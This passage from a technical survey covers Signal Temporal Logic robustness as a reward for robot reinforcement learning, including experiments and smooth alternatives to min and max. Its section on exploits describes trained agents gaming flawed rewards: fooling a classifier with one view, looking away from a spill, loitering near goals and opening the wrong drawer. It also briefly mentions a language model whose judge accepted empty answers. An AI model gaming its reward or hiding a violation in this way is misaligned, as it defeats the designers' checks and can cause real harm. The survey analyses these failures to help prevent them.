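| at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
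| value so far, every step | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.05 |
| change in value so far | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |

Without discounting, the changes always add up to the final robustness. Rewarding the full robustness value at every step creates a different objective, in which the timing of an error matters. If the false positive had come at step 1, the agent would have received 0.10 five times, for a total of 0.50.

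Wang and colleagues obtain step rewards from an approximation to the maximum:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)) ≤ max(x₁, …, xₙ) + (log n)/β

A larger β makes the approximation tighter. Since the logarithm of a sum increases with the sum, the method drops the logarithm and gives a reward at each step of e^(βx) for "eventually" and −e^(−βx) for "always", where x is the robustness of the inner formula over the last few steps.

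Dropping the logarithm also removes the protection against errors. At β = 50, the value used in the experiments, overestimating a margin by 0.1 multiplies the reward at that step by e⁵, or about 148. This weakness did not show up in the experiments because their predicates were exact positions on a grid.

#### What the agent has to remember

Step rewards can depend on the past, so Jones and colleagues gave the agent a memory of its last τ positions, where τ is the number of steps needed to evaluate the part of the formula inside the outermost "eventually" or "always". For example, a robot has to remember four positions to check that it visits two regions every four steps. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with τ, so this approach is impractical for long time limits.

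Bozkurt and colleagues use a reward machine with a clock. The clock records how long ago each time limit started, so the machine does not have to store the positions in between. The machine needs a new memory entry for each time limit still running, so a formula that creates many at once can fill the memory.

Their machine also grades its predicates, but with probabilities instead of robustness. It converts each exact margin into a probability by treating the margin as if it contained random noise. In their worked example, the target region runs from 3 to 5, and a robot at 3.1 counts as inside with probability 0.6. The machine divides its probability among its possible states accordingly and gives a reward proportional to the share in accepting states. The noise is a way to reward larger margins and does not come from a sensor or a classifier.

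Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, reduce the memory to the current time. Before training, they compute a "spatiotemporal tube", a region that moves and changes shape over the episode, such that any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube, the reward at each step is proportional to

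(radius of the tube) − (distance from its centre)

These rewards add up over the episode, so independent errors tend to cancel, whereas a maximum would select the largest error. But the sum can also hide a violation, because a robot can leave the tube briefly and still earn a high total. The method also requires the designer to know where the goal and obstacles are in the robot's coordinates. There is no obvious way to define a tube for a predicate such as "the cup is held" when it is judged from an image.

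#### Intervals for unfinished episodes

Before an episode ends, its final robustness is unknown but bounded. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use an existing algorithm to compute the lowest and highest values still possible. After step 3 of the running example, the largest goal margin so far is −0.40 and the smallest "not hazard" margin is 0.40. Future margins can range from −0.5 to 0.5, so the final robustness can range from −0.5 to 0.40. After step 4 of the first version, the upper limit is 0.30, and the lower limit is still −0.5 because the robot might enter the hazard at the last step.

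Gómez Ruiz and colleagues likewise argue that, for long formulas in general, values partway through an episode are poor predictors of the outcome. They therefore use short formulas, such as "too close to another car for ten steps", as events for a reward machine. An event occurs when the lower limit of the formula's robustness interval rises above a chosen threshold, or the upper limit falls below a chosen threshold. The interval covers uncertainty about the future but not errors in the scores already received. If the error in those scores is known to be at most d, extending the interval by d at each end would cover both.

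#### Learning with max and min directly

The remaining approach changes the learning algorithm instead of the reward. Standard algorithms rely on a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next state. For the task "stay safe until you reach the target", Sharpless, So and colleagues, in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, replace the sum:

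V(s) = min( q(s), max( r(s), V(best next state) ) )

Here r is the target margin and q is the safety margin. The value of a state is the best robustness the agent can achieve from it, and each update carries information about a distant target back one step. The training version adds a discount factor, which guarantees a unique solution. This solution approaches the true value as the factor approaches 1. Jones and colleagues had already used a simpler rule of this kind for "eventually", which keeps the larger of the current robustness and the discounted value of the next state.

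The error bound still holds when the robot chooses its actions, provided its movements are predictable. Choosing the best action only adds one more maximum, so if the margins are within d of the truth, the values are too. But the bound d must now hold in every state the robot could reach, including states missing from the classifier's test set.

A task with several parts needs more than one such equation. The best value for "reach the target and always stay safe" can be lower than the best value for either part alone, because the actions that achieve one may prevent the other. Sharpless and colleagues prove that a large class of formulas can be split into a graph of simpler values, each with its own equation. The graph is a chain if N targets must be visited in a fixed order, but it has about 2^N values if they can be visited in any order.

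These results assume that outcomes are certain. Sharpless and colleagues note that randomness turns the equalities into inequalities. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two margins is 0.1 and which is −0.1. Each margin averages zero, but the smaller one is always −0.1. A noisy classifier introduces this kind of randomness even if the robot moves predictably.

### Experiments with robustness rewards

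Jones and colleagues compared an agent that maximised the probability of satisfying the formula with one that maximised expected robustness. Both moved through a simulated grid with noisy steering and received exact positions. In the first task, the robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for the next few. After 300 training episodes each, both agents succeeded every time. Mean robustness was 0.23 for the agent trained to maximise probability and 0.26 for the agent trained to maximise robustness.

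The second task was to visit a blue region and a green region every four time units. After 1,200 episodes, the agent trained on robustness always succeeded (mean robustness 0.1052) and the other never did (mean robustness −0.6432).

Jones and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit. A route that almost alternates between the regions in time receives no reward under the Boolean scheme, so the agent searches at random until it succeeds. Robustness gives that route a less negative value, which guides the search. With unlimited training, the agent that maximises probability would succeed at least as often. The advantage of robustness is therefore that the agent learns faster, and this depends on near misses receiving accurate values. Middling scores for scenes that only look right would mislead the search.

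The paper also proves that, for "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest expected robustness has the highest probability of success. One condition is that states closer to success are at least as likely as states farther from it to exceed any given level of robustness. A classifier that gives high scores to a place far from the goal violates that condition.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023, but also required the robot to succeed even if it ran slightly late. One agent maximised the probability of meeting this requirement, and the other maximised the lowest robustness over the possible delays. Each trained for 10,000 episodes on exact grid positions. When the task was to reach a storage area and stay there, the first agent succeeded 96.7% of the time and the second 95.7%. When it was to patrol between two stations, the rates were 64.8% and 65.7%. The robustness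 reward moved the robot towards the centre of the storage area, raising its mean robustness from 0.99 to 1.27, but made almost no difference to success. Wang and colleagues suggest that the exponential conversion made the two rewards numerically similar.

#### A robot that makes toast

Li and colleagues tested robustness as a reward on a physical two-armed Baxter robot that had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the robot to avoid the table and the toaster's body, reach the slot, keep the gripper closed until then, and keep it open afterwards. Joint sensors and a motion-tracking system measured the quantities in the predicates, so the experiment used no learned classifier.

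The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials. A hand-designed reward, based on distances to the slot and the toaster and on the position of the gripper, failed because the robot never learned when to let go. That reward was a weighted sum, and the researchers had to tune the weights. Robustness instead takes the minimum over the requirements, so learning concentrates on whichever one is furthest from being met.

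In simulation, the agent trained on robustness did about as well as one trained on a carefully tuned distance reward at reaching one goal, and considerably better at visiting three goals in order. However, the comparison scored agents by robustness, which favours the agent trained on it. Li and colleagues chose this measure because the other rewards had no fixed meaning and a positive robustness guarantees success. The toaster trials do not have this bias, but ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

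#### Results from 2026

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested their combination of STL and reward machines on a grid task in which the agent picks up a key and opens a door. The simulator supplied exact predicate values. On the largest grid, 12 by 12 cells, their agent earned a mean reward of 0.979 over five training runs, compared with 0.197 for a standard agent. On a 7 by 7 grid, both agents earned 0.972.

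The large difference does not isolate the effect of robustness, because the reward machine also tracked progress for the agent. There was also little to grade, since "has the key" is either true or false. Their cart-pole task makes better use of temporal logic. The cart had to visit one region and then move to another, but some agents stayed near the first, where they already earned a steady reward. To prevent this, the episode ended early if a formula detected a long stay on the wrong side. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of around 3,000, whereas some had stalled near 800 without the formula.

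Bozkurt and colleagues tested grading more directly. They trained agents in five simulated environments, from a cart-pole to a robotic hand. Each agent had to move a position signal above 3 and then below −3 while keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required a return to the central region within 30 steps of each visit. The simulator supplied the exact position. The agents trained with competing methods received the robustness so far as a reward at every step. For memory, they had either a record of up to 500 past observations or a recurrent neural network.

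On the easier version, agents trained with the reward machine quickly reached 100% success and beat the competing agents in every environment but one. On the harder version, the competing agents did much worse, while those trained with the reward machine stayed at or near the best possible success rate. Bozkurt and colleagues also tested the machine with hard thresholds instead of graded probabilities, and found generally about the same success rate but smaller margins. In these tasks, tracking progress and deadlines mattered more for success than grading did.

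Jagabathula and colleagues tested their tube reward on a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a simulated spacecraft, and assumed that the full state was known exactly. They show trajectories that satisfy the formulas but report no success rates. The cart left its tube between seconds 10 and 12 and then returned. They present this as tolerance of small violations but acknowledge that such an excursion could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting.

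Sharpless and colleagues report the longest tasks. Their agent reliably visited up to 128 targets in a fixed order while avoiding buildings, and consistently outperformed a standard algorithm that received robustness as its reward. In another task, a drone and a four-legged robot herded three other drones through a gap. The predicates came from the robots' known states, not from learned classifiers.

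They warn that graded robustness can lead to unintended behaviour even when the agent satisfies the formula. For instance, after reaching a target, an agent may travel far away from it just to increase its safety margin. Their experiments mostly used two-valued predicates, so the 128-target result supports the decomposition and the new Bellman equations but offers little evidence for graded robustness.

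## How an agent can exploit min and max

The robustness bound limits how far a given classifier error can move the reward, but a learning agent can influence which errors occur. Because min and max each return one input and hide the rest, some errors raise the reward far more than others. This effect, known as masking or shadowing, also affects the agent's incentives, since letting a hidden input get worse does not lower the reward.

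| Feature of the reward | Exploit | Seen in trained agents? |
|---|---|---|
| "Eventually" keeps only the best step | Find one view that fools the classifier | Yes, with learned rewards but no formula |
| "Always" and "and" keep only the worst input | Let everything else slide to that level | No, derived from the formulas |
| An implication holds if its trigger is absent | Avoid the trigger, or hide it from the classifier | Avoiding yes, with exact labels; hiding no |
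| Predicates have different units | Improve only the one that sets the minimum | No, but researchers warn of it |
| The agent receives robustness at every step | Stay near the goal instead of finishing | Only with a related reward |

Each experiment behind the last column includes only some of these three elements: STL robustness, learned predicates and an agent that exploits them.

### One convincing view is enough

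Suppose the task is F goal, an episode has 100 steps, and the margin is again the score minus 0.5. One robot drives to the goal, where the classifier gives a score of 0.90, and earns 0.40. Another finds a spot where a reflection on the floor raises the score to 0.97. It passes through once and earns 0.47, whatever happens at the other 99 steps. Boolean satisfaction would give both robots the same reward, but robustness gives the higher reward to the robot that never reached the goal. Random noise also raises the maximum, but an agent that returns to the same spot gets the full error in every episode.

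In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a success classifier as the reward for robot tasks such as placing a book on a shelf. They explain that a policy can exploit this reward by reaching states unlike the classifier's training images, where its outputs are unreliable.

Their remedy is to show a person the unlabelled state with the highest predicted chance of success, which is also the state a maximum would select, and add the person's answer to the training data. Asking about these states worked better than asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, and 25 to 75 questions per training run were enough on real robots. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, describes an alternative called VICE, which adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set as a failure and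 then updates the classifier.

More recent reward models have the same weakness. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it. An "eventually" formula that used this score would reward a robot for carrying the toy over the towel once.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a policy trains on such a score. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward was the success probability that a model called Robometer gave to the last frame. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes and the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

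| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, last frame | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Robometer, published recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| Simulator's true completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The last-frame reward resembles F G goal. The published recipe is closer to F goal because it rewards predicted progress, subtracts a small penalty at each step, and ends the episode as soon as the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, the probability exceeded this threshold in 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes. The problem carried over to a physical robot arm, where policies trained in simulation on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the true signal.

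A false success can become more common during training even if it scores lower than a real one. Luo and colleagues show that, when training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above that of the episodes it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, slightly less than the 0.64 for successes but much more than the overall average of 0.32. Most of the other failures made little progress and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Because the success rate also rose, it would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

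A designer can also use this rule as a test before training, by running the initial policy, labeling its failures, and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the episodes it competes with. The test was right in all nine of Gupta and Joshi's studies, and in seven they made the prediction in advance. But it can't detect a failure that the initial policy never produces. In one study they cover, a language model learned to produce answers that its judge wrongly accepted, 88% of which were empty, and training collapsed in five of ten runs.

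False positives can also do more harm than false negatives when the agent cannot seek them out. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at random in both directions and found that false positives slowed learning more. That result comes from one learning algorithm, and the later programming experiments with random errors found little difference.

### Letting the other requirements slide

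With "always", the reward depends only on the agent's worst step. Suppose a robot must keep clear of walls for 100 steps, and a narrow doorway leaves it only 5 cm of clearance at one step. The robustness of "always clear of the walls" is 5 cm whether the robot stays half a metre from the walls for the rest of the route or follows them at 5 cm all the way.

If the errors in the computed clearances are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a single step at 5 cm has a 0.6% chance of contact, and 100 such steps have a 46% chance of at least one contact. The robot gains nothing from the extra risk under this reward alone, but any small advantage, such as a shorter route, makes following the walls the higher-reward policy.

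With "and", an agent can trade one requirement for another. In the first version of the running example, the goal part is worth 0.10 and the hazard part 0.30. Suppose a route nearer the hazard raises the highest goal score from 0.60 to 0.65 and the highest hazard score from 0.20 to 0.35. Both parts are then worth 0.15, so the reward rises from 0.10 to 0.15 while the safety margin halves.

A single faulty predicate can remove the incentive to satisfy the rest of the formula. If a stain on the lens keeps the hazard score at 0.90, the hazard part caps the reward at −0.40. Once the goal score reaches 0.10 at any step, raising it further doesn't change the reward, so a robot far from the goal has no incentive to approach it. Boolean satisfaction has the same problem, because the reward is 0 whatever the robot does.

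No experiment here shows a trained agent neglecting a requirement because min masked it. Li and colleagues describe focusing on the worst requirement as an advantage in their toast experiment. Their robot quivered slightly as it moved, which they attribute to the formula not limiting joint effort. That requirement was missing rather than masked, but a masked requirement also has no influence on the reward until it becomes the worst one.

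### Not seeing the spill

A cleaning robot might be given the formula G(spill → F wiped). Like the red-light rule, it holds if no step is labelled as a spill. At each step, the value of the implication is the larger of the margin by which the spill is absent and the best later margin for "wiped". The formula's robustness is the smallest of these values across all steps.

| Behaviour | Highest spill score | Best wiped score | Robustness |
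|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the spill and ignores it | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Sees the spill and wipes it | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Looks away throughout | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Looking away earns the most reward. In general, it earns more than wiping whenever the classifier's confidence that no spill is in view exceeds its confidence that a wiped floor is in view. It is also easier to learn, because turning the camera takes fewer coordinated movements than wiping. With Boolean satisfaction, wiping and looking away both earn 1, so even a slight penalty for effort favours looking away.

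Formal verification, the mathematical checking of systems against specifications, has long dealt with this problem in cases where no agent is exploiting the specification. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes "antecedent failure", in which a rule of the form "always, if p then q" holds because p never occurs. A standard test replaces q with "false". If the rule still holds, q played no part in satisfying it. For the cleaning robot, the test formula is G ¬spill, which the third robot's labels satisfy and the second robot's do not.

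*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) applied this test to trained agents. In one grid world, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. If it entered an optional "act" square, it had to visit a "reset" square later. Two eight-move routes satisfied the formula, one through both squares and one that avoided "act".

He trained 50 agents with each of three rewards and measured how often the reset rule made no difference in their successful episodes. Among agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula, this share was 24 percentage points higher than among other agents with equal success and return. Among agents also rewarded for progress towards satisfying it, the share was 17 points lower. Both rewards have the same set of best policies, so the difference comes from which of those policies the agents learned. In a taxi task, agents trained with each of the three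 rewards avoided the maintenance warning that would have required an extra stop.

These agents had exact labels and avoided the trigger itself, which the formula allows, rather than hiding it from a classifier. The driving agent that ran red lights in reverse, when its camera could not see the colour, came closer to hiding a trigger, but its reward depended on the true labels. Current models do make the errors an agent would need to hide a trigger. *SOLE-R1* lists missed brief events and unclear object states in incomplete views among the recurring mistakes of every model it tested.

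Bacchiani recommends using tests that force the trigger to occur and, when two policies are otherwise equal, choosing the one that exercises the rule. Tests for the cleaning robot would start some episodes with a spill in its path. A designer could also run the "spill" classifier on images from a fixed camera that the robot cannot turn or block.

### One unit outweighs another

Mismatched units can let one predicate set the minimum, as in the cart-pole formula. The toast-making robot's gripper position runs from 0 to 100, whereas distances are in metres. Suppose the gripper is 30 units short of its required position and the arm is 0.2 metres outside the toaster slot. Without rescaling, the two margins are −30 and −0.2, so the reward is −30. Moving the gripper 29 units closer to its required position raises the reward by 29, while moving only the arm to the slot doesn't change the reward.

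Once both requirements hold, the arm's margin becomes the smaller number, at a few hundredths of a metre, so the gripper can lose nearly all of its margin without changing the minimum. The predicate with large numbers therefore determines the minimum while it fails, and the one with small numbers determines it when both succeed.

Logits create the same problem for learned predicates. If the arm's margin is 0.05 metres and a classifier gives "cup held" a logit of 3 (a probability of 95%), the minimum is the arm's margin, so the reward is 0.05. The robot could loosen its grip until the logit fell to 0.05 (a probability of 51%) without changing the reward.

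In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh also warn that scale can make training erratic when a formula has several parts. Neither their experiments nor the toast experiment compared training with and without rescaling, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

### Staying near the goal

Rewarding an agent with robustness at every step can give it a reason to delay finishing. Suppose the task is F goal, the agent receives the robustness so far at each step, and reaching the goal ends the episode. At a spot near the goal, the classifier gives a false score of 0.60, for a robustness of 0.10. At the goal, the score is 0.90 and the robustness is 0.40, but the agent receives it only once. An agent that waits at the nearby spot for five steps has received 0.50, more than it would have received by going straight to the goal.

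The agent does not have to stay at that spot, because an early false positive gives it reward at every later step, as in the running example.

More generally, suppose waiting earns h at each step for n steps, and finishing now earns R once. With a discount factor γ below 1, waiting earns more if

h (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) > R

With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, an h of 0.10 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 10, so discounting offers little protection unless γ is low or the reward for finishing is large.

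The incentive reverses when the robustness is negative. A robot that receives −0.45 at each of 100 steps ends with a total of −45. If a crash ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, crashing immediately would be the better policy.

Rewarding only the change in robustness removes both incentives when there is no discounting. The robot that waits receives 0.10 in total, and the one that finishes receives 0.40. Bacchiani proves that adding one reward of this kind to a reward for satisfying the formula leaves the set of best policies unchanged. In two grid tasks that required visiting colours in order, all 39 agents with the added reward learned to do so, while none of the 39 without it did.

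Trained agents have loitered under a related reward. In the cart-pole task from Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, some agents stayed near the first region for 2 points per step when they could have earned more by moving to the second, which gave 10. They were stuck on an inferior policy rather than exploiting a reward that favoured waiting. The task also awarded fixed amounts and used STL only to define events.

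Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used robustness as the reward at each step, computed over short stretches of the episode, and report no loitering. But their tasks were to balance a pole and to fly a drone to a point and hover there, so staying put was largely what the robot was supposed to do. They did find an exploit in the usual cart-pole reward, which gives a point for every step the pole stays up. The cart could drift slowly and still be within bounds when the episode ended. Their formula countered this by requiring the cart to slow almost to a stop repeatedly.

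The most direct test is in the experiments by Bozkurt and colleagues, where the competing agents received the robustness so far at every step. Bozkurt and colleagues attribute these agents' poor results on the task with deadlines to the difficulty of learning time limits from past observations. The success rates do not show whether any agents loitered.

### Fooling one check or all of them

The minimum can also protect against exploitation. If a formula joins several separate checks with "and", the agent has to fool all of them to get a high reward, whereas with "or" it only has to fool one.

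| How the errors are related | "And": all three fooled | "Or": at least one fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 27% |
| Mostly shared | 8% | 14% |

In the second row, 8% of behaviours fool all three checks for the same reason, and the remaining errors are independent. The chance of fooling all three is 80 times as high as in the first row, even though each check is as accurate as before. Adding more checks with the same weakness cannot bring that chance below 8%.

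An agent that searches long enough can fool even independent checks. If 0.1% of behaviours pass all three, an agent that tries 1,000 unrelated behaviours has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. Grading makes the search easier because the minimum rises whenever the agent improves its lowest score. The agent can therefore work on one check at a time, whereas a Boolean verdict doesn't change until the agent has fooled all of them.

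The same reasoning applies over time. A designer might replace "eventually at the goal" with "eventually at the goal for ten steps in a row". Ten false positives in a row are almost impossible if they are independent and occur at 5% of steps, but if a particular pose causes them, the robot can satisfy the formula by holding that pose.

The drawer experiments show that checks can easily share an error. Luo and colleagues also trained policies with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points. Taking the minimum of the two models' scores would probably offer limited protection, although the study did not test this, and the average scores do not show how often both models overrate the same episode. The researchers also tried subtracting Robometer's score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer, but the result still ranked wrong-drawer failures above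 successes.

They also tried setting the reward to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moved. This is equivalent to adding "and always leave the other objects alone" to the task and checking it with exact information from the simulator. The rule failed on the drawer task because successful robots also nudged the other drawers and lost their reward. Each condition added to a conjunction makes false successes harder to achieve, but it can also cause a real success to be rejected.

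Changing the images used to compute the score worked better. After each episode, the researchers put the unnamed objects back in their starting positions in the simulator, rendered the images again and gave them to the same Robometer model. This removed the credit for opening the wrong drawer without taking reward away from a robot that had only nudged it. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points during training, about as much as with the true completion signal. In a block-stacking task where training on the original score had raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, training on the new score eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. The method needs a simulator during training, but the improvement carried over to the physical robot, where the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%.

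## Replacing min and max with smooth or averaging functions

Min and max each return a single input, so an algorithm that adjusts a path to raise its robustness improves only one predicate at one step. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, give an example in which this causes failure. A simulated vehicle travels from a fixed start to a fixed end through nine positions, each at most 1.5 units from the last, and one of them has to lie inside a circle. On the initial path, the second position is closest to the circle. A close approximation of max therefore pulls only that position towards the circle, but it cannot get there because it must stay within 1.5 units of the start. Later positions could have reached the circle but were barely pulled towards it.

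Min and max also make learning less stable, because the gradient (the rate at which the reward changes with each input) jumps whenever a different input becomes the minimum or maximum. Designers therefore look for functions that are smooth (have no such jumps), that avoid masking by giving every input some influence, or that do both.

The function chosen for "and" also determines "or", "always" and "eventually". Reversing the signs of its inputs and its result gives "or". Applying "and" across time steps gives "always", and applying "or" across them gives "eventually".

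### Five replacements for "and"

In the formulas below, x₁, …, xₙ are the margins and m is the smallest of them. Log-sum-exp, which Wang and colleagues used to approximate max, has this form for "and":

−(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

The log-sum-exp soft minimum is smooth everywhere but can fall below the true minimum by up to (log n)/β, and the matching soft maximum, used for "or", can exceed the true maximum by the same amount. With β = 10 and 100 inputs, the gap can reach ln(100)/10 = 0.46. A robot with a goal margin of −0.40 at all 100 steps therefore gets +0.06 for F goal, even if the classifier makes no errors. Keeping the gap below 0.05 would take a β of about 92. An input 0.1 above the minimum would then have only a ten-thousandth of the minimum's influence, so the minimum would again mask larger inputs.

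A designer can at least choose whether smoothing overestimates or underestimates the exact value. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) describes a combination that uses log-sum-exp for min and a weighted average for max, neither of which can exceed the exact value. A positive result then guarantees that the margins satisfy the formula, but a negative result does not prove a violation. The guarantee covers smoothing errors but not errors in the margins.

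Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, use softmax weighting, an average in which the smallest input has the largest weight. When m is positive, the value is

Σ xᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(−ν(xᵢ − m)/m)

When m is negative, the weights become e^(ν(xᵢ − m)/m), and m·e^((xᵢ − m)/m) replaces each xᵢ. These replacements are always negative, so a large positive margin cannot outweigh a violation. When m is zero, the value is also zero.

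The arithmetic-geometric mean, which Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, credit to Mehdipour and colleagues (2019), uses two formulas. If every margin is positive, the value is

((1 + x₁) × … × (1 + xₙ))^(1/n) − 1

Otherwise, the value is the sum of the negative margins divided by n. This makes the value jump at the threshold. In the running example, the "eventually" part jumps from −0.30 to 0 when the goal score at step 4 reaches 0.5.

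Uzun and colleagues propose a generalised mean that closes this jump. In its simplest form, it is approximately

(x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) if every margin is positive, and −√((1/n) Σ min(xᵢ, 0)²) otherwise

A small constant ε smooths the join between the two.

Singh and Saha's own measure, SSS (short for "smoothened summation subtraction"), is an average with a penalty for uneven margins:

(x₁ + … + xₙ − δ·erf(μδ)) / n

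Here δ is a smooth approximation of the gap between the largest and smallest margins, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input increases from 0.

The last two columns of this table apply each function to the whole formula in the running example.

| Function | Sound | Smooth | Avoids masking | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min | yes | no | no | 0.10 | −0.05 |
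| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | no | yes | only if β is low | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Softmax weighting, ν = 3 | yes | except at ties for the minimum | partly | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | no | only if all signs agree | 0.19 | −0.16 |
| Generalised mean | yes | yes | only if all signs agree | 0.13 | −0.18 |
| SSS, μ = 0.3 | no | yes | mostly | −0.01 | −0.04 |

Every sound function rewards the false success in the first version, because the function's sign must match the verdict from the thresholded scores. SSS gives a negative value because one high score among five has little effect on an average, whether that score comes from a classifier error or a real visit lasting one step.

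### Why no function has every property

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no definition of "and" can be sound, smooth and idempotent at once. An "and" is idempotent if combining a number with itself returns that number, just as "p and p" means p.

Suppose a function A(x, y) has all three properties. For any fixed positive y, soundness requires A to change from negative to positive as x crosses zero, so by continuity A(0, y) = 0. The slope of A in y at (0, 0) is therefore 0, and the same argument with x and y swapped shows that its slope in x there is also 0. Because A is smooth, raising both inputs from 0 to a tiny number ε then leaves A unchanged, to a first approximation. But idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, which is a slope of 1, so no such function exists.

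None of these replacements is fully smooth, sound and idempotent. Softmax weighting and the arithmetic-geometric mean are not fully smooth, and SSS is not sound. Log-sum-exp is neither sound nor idempotent, since combining 100 equal margins with β = 10 gives a value 0.46 below the shared margin.

The generalised mean misses idempotence by only √ε, or 0.0001 at the setting Uzun and colleagues use, but it is extremely steep near zero. In the running example, raising the goal score at step 4 from 0.499 to 0.500 moves the "eventually" part from −0.117 to 0, a change more than 100 times as large. Min and max never enlarge an error, but with the generalised mean a noisy classifier would produce something close to a jump near the threshold.

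A different side effect of softmax weighting is that an agent can lose reward by improving a requirement. Varnai and Dimarogonas also wanted the function to behave the same at any scale, and they show that any function with all their required properties must sometimes fall as an input rises. For example, if one margin stays at −1 while the other rises from −1, the combined value climbs to about −0.92, when the second margin is near −0.65, and then falls back towards −1.

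They compared three of these functions on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two regions within four seconds. They ran each setting 25 times, using exact positions. Without hints about timing, the learning algorithm found a feasible solution in 84% of runs with min, 60% with softmax weighting and 48% with the arithmetic-geometric mean. With a weak hint, the rates were 100%, 100% and 28%. Softmax weighting did not succeed more often than min, but when it did succeed, the algorithm learned to satisfy the task 20–25% sooner.

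*Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2021) compares six robustness measures on a simulated robot arm that had to visit three regions on schedule. With one optimiser, 27.4% of attempts succeeded with softmax weighting and 12.7% with min. With another, the rates were 6.7% and 1.7%. Each experiment had only about 60 attempts, so the second comparison is roughly four successes against one.

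### What happens to noise

Averaging reduces independent noise. If 100 margins each have an independent error with standard deviation 0.1, the error of their average has standard deviation 0.1/√100 = 0.01. But if a smudge on the lens raises all 100 margins by 0.1, the average is also 0.1 too high.

Averaging can also shrink the signal more than the noise. The true goal margins of the two robots in the earlier example differ at only one step in 100, by 0.4. Their averages therefore differ by 0.4/100 = 0.004, which is less than the remaining noise of 0.01, whereas max still left a difference of about 0.15. This makes an average far better suited to conditions that should hold throughout an episode, such as staying upright, than to brief events such as an arrival or a collision.

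Log-sum-exp gives steadier values than max but has a larger bias. With β = 10, the same noise and 100 equal true margins, its "eventually" is about 0.51 too high on average, of which 0.46 comes from the approximation itself. The average error for max is about 0.25. If each of the n margins is within d of its true value, a single "and", "or", "always" or "eventually" is within d + (log n)/β of the true robustness. Nested operators add further approximation errors.

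### When one requirement makes up for another

A sum or average lets an agent violate one requirement and make up the lost reward on another. Suppose a careful robot has a goal margin of 0.05 and a hazard margin of 0.20. A reckless robot cuts through the edge of the hazard and gets a clearer view of the goal, so its goal margin is 0.50 and its hazard margin is −0.10.

| Function for "and" | Careful robot | Reckless robot |
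|---|---|---|
| Min | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Plain average | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| SSS, μ = 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Both averages give a higher score to the robot that enters the hazard. If the agent finds a view that fools the goal classifier, the false increase in goal score can also offset a correctly detected violation. Joining several checks with "and" gives less protection under averaging, because fooling any one of them raises the reward.

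The penalty in SSS limits how far a high margin on one requirement can offset a violation of another. With two requirements and μ = 0.3, a high margin on one can raise the value at most about 0.40 above the margin of the other, so any violation deeper than that gives a negative value. The limit is much weaker for the "always" operator because the penalty is also divided by the number of steps. If a robot has a hazard margin of 0.40 at 99 steps and collides at one step, with a margin of −0.50, "always" evaluates to −0.50 with min and 0.39 with SSS, so the collision lowers the SSS value by only about 0.01.

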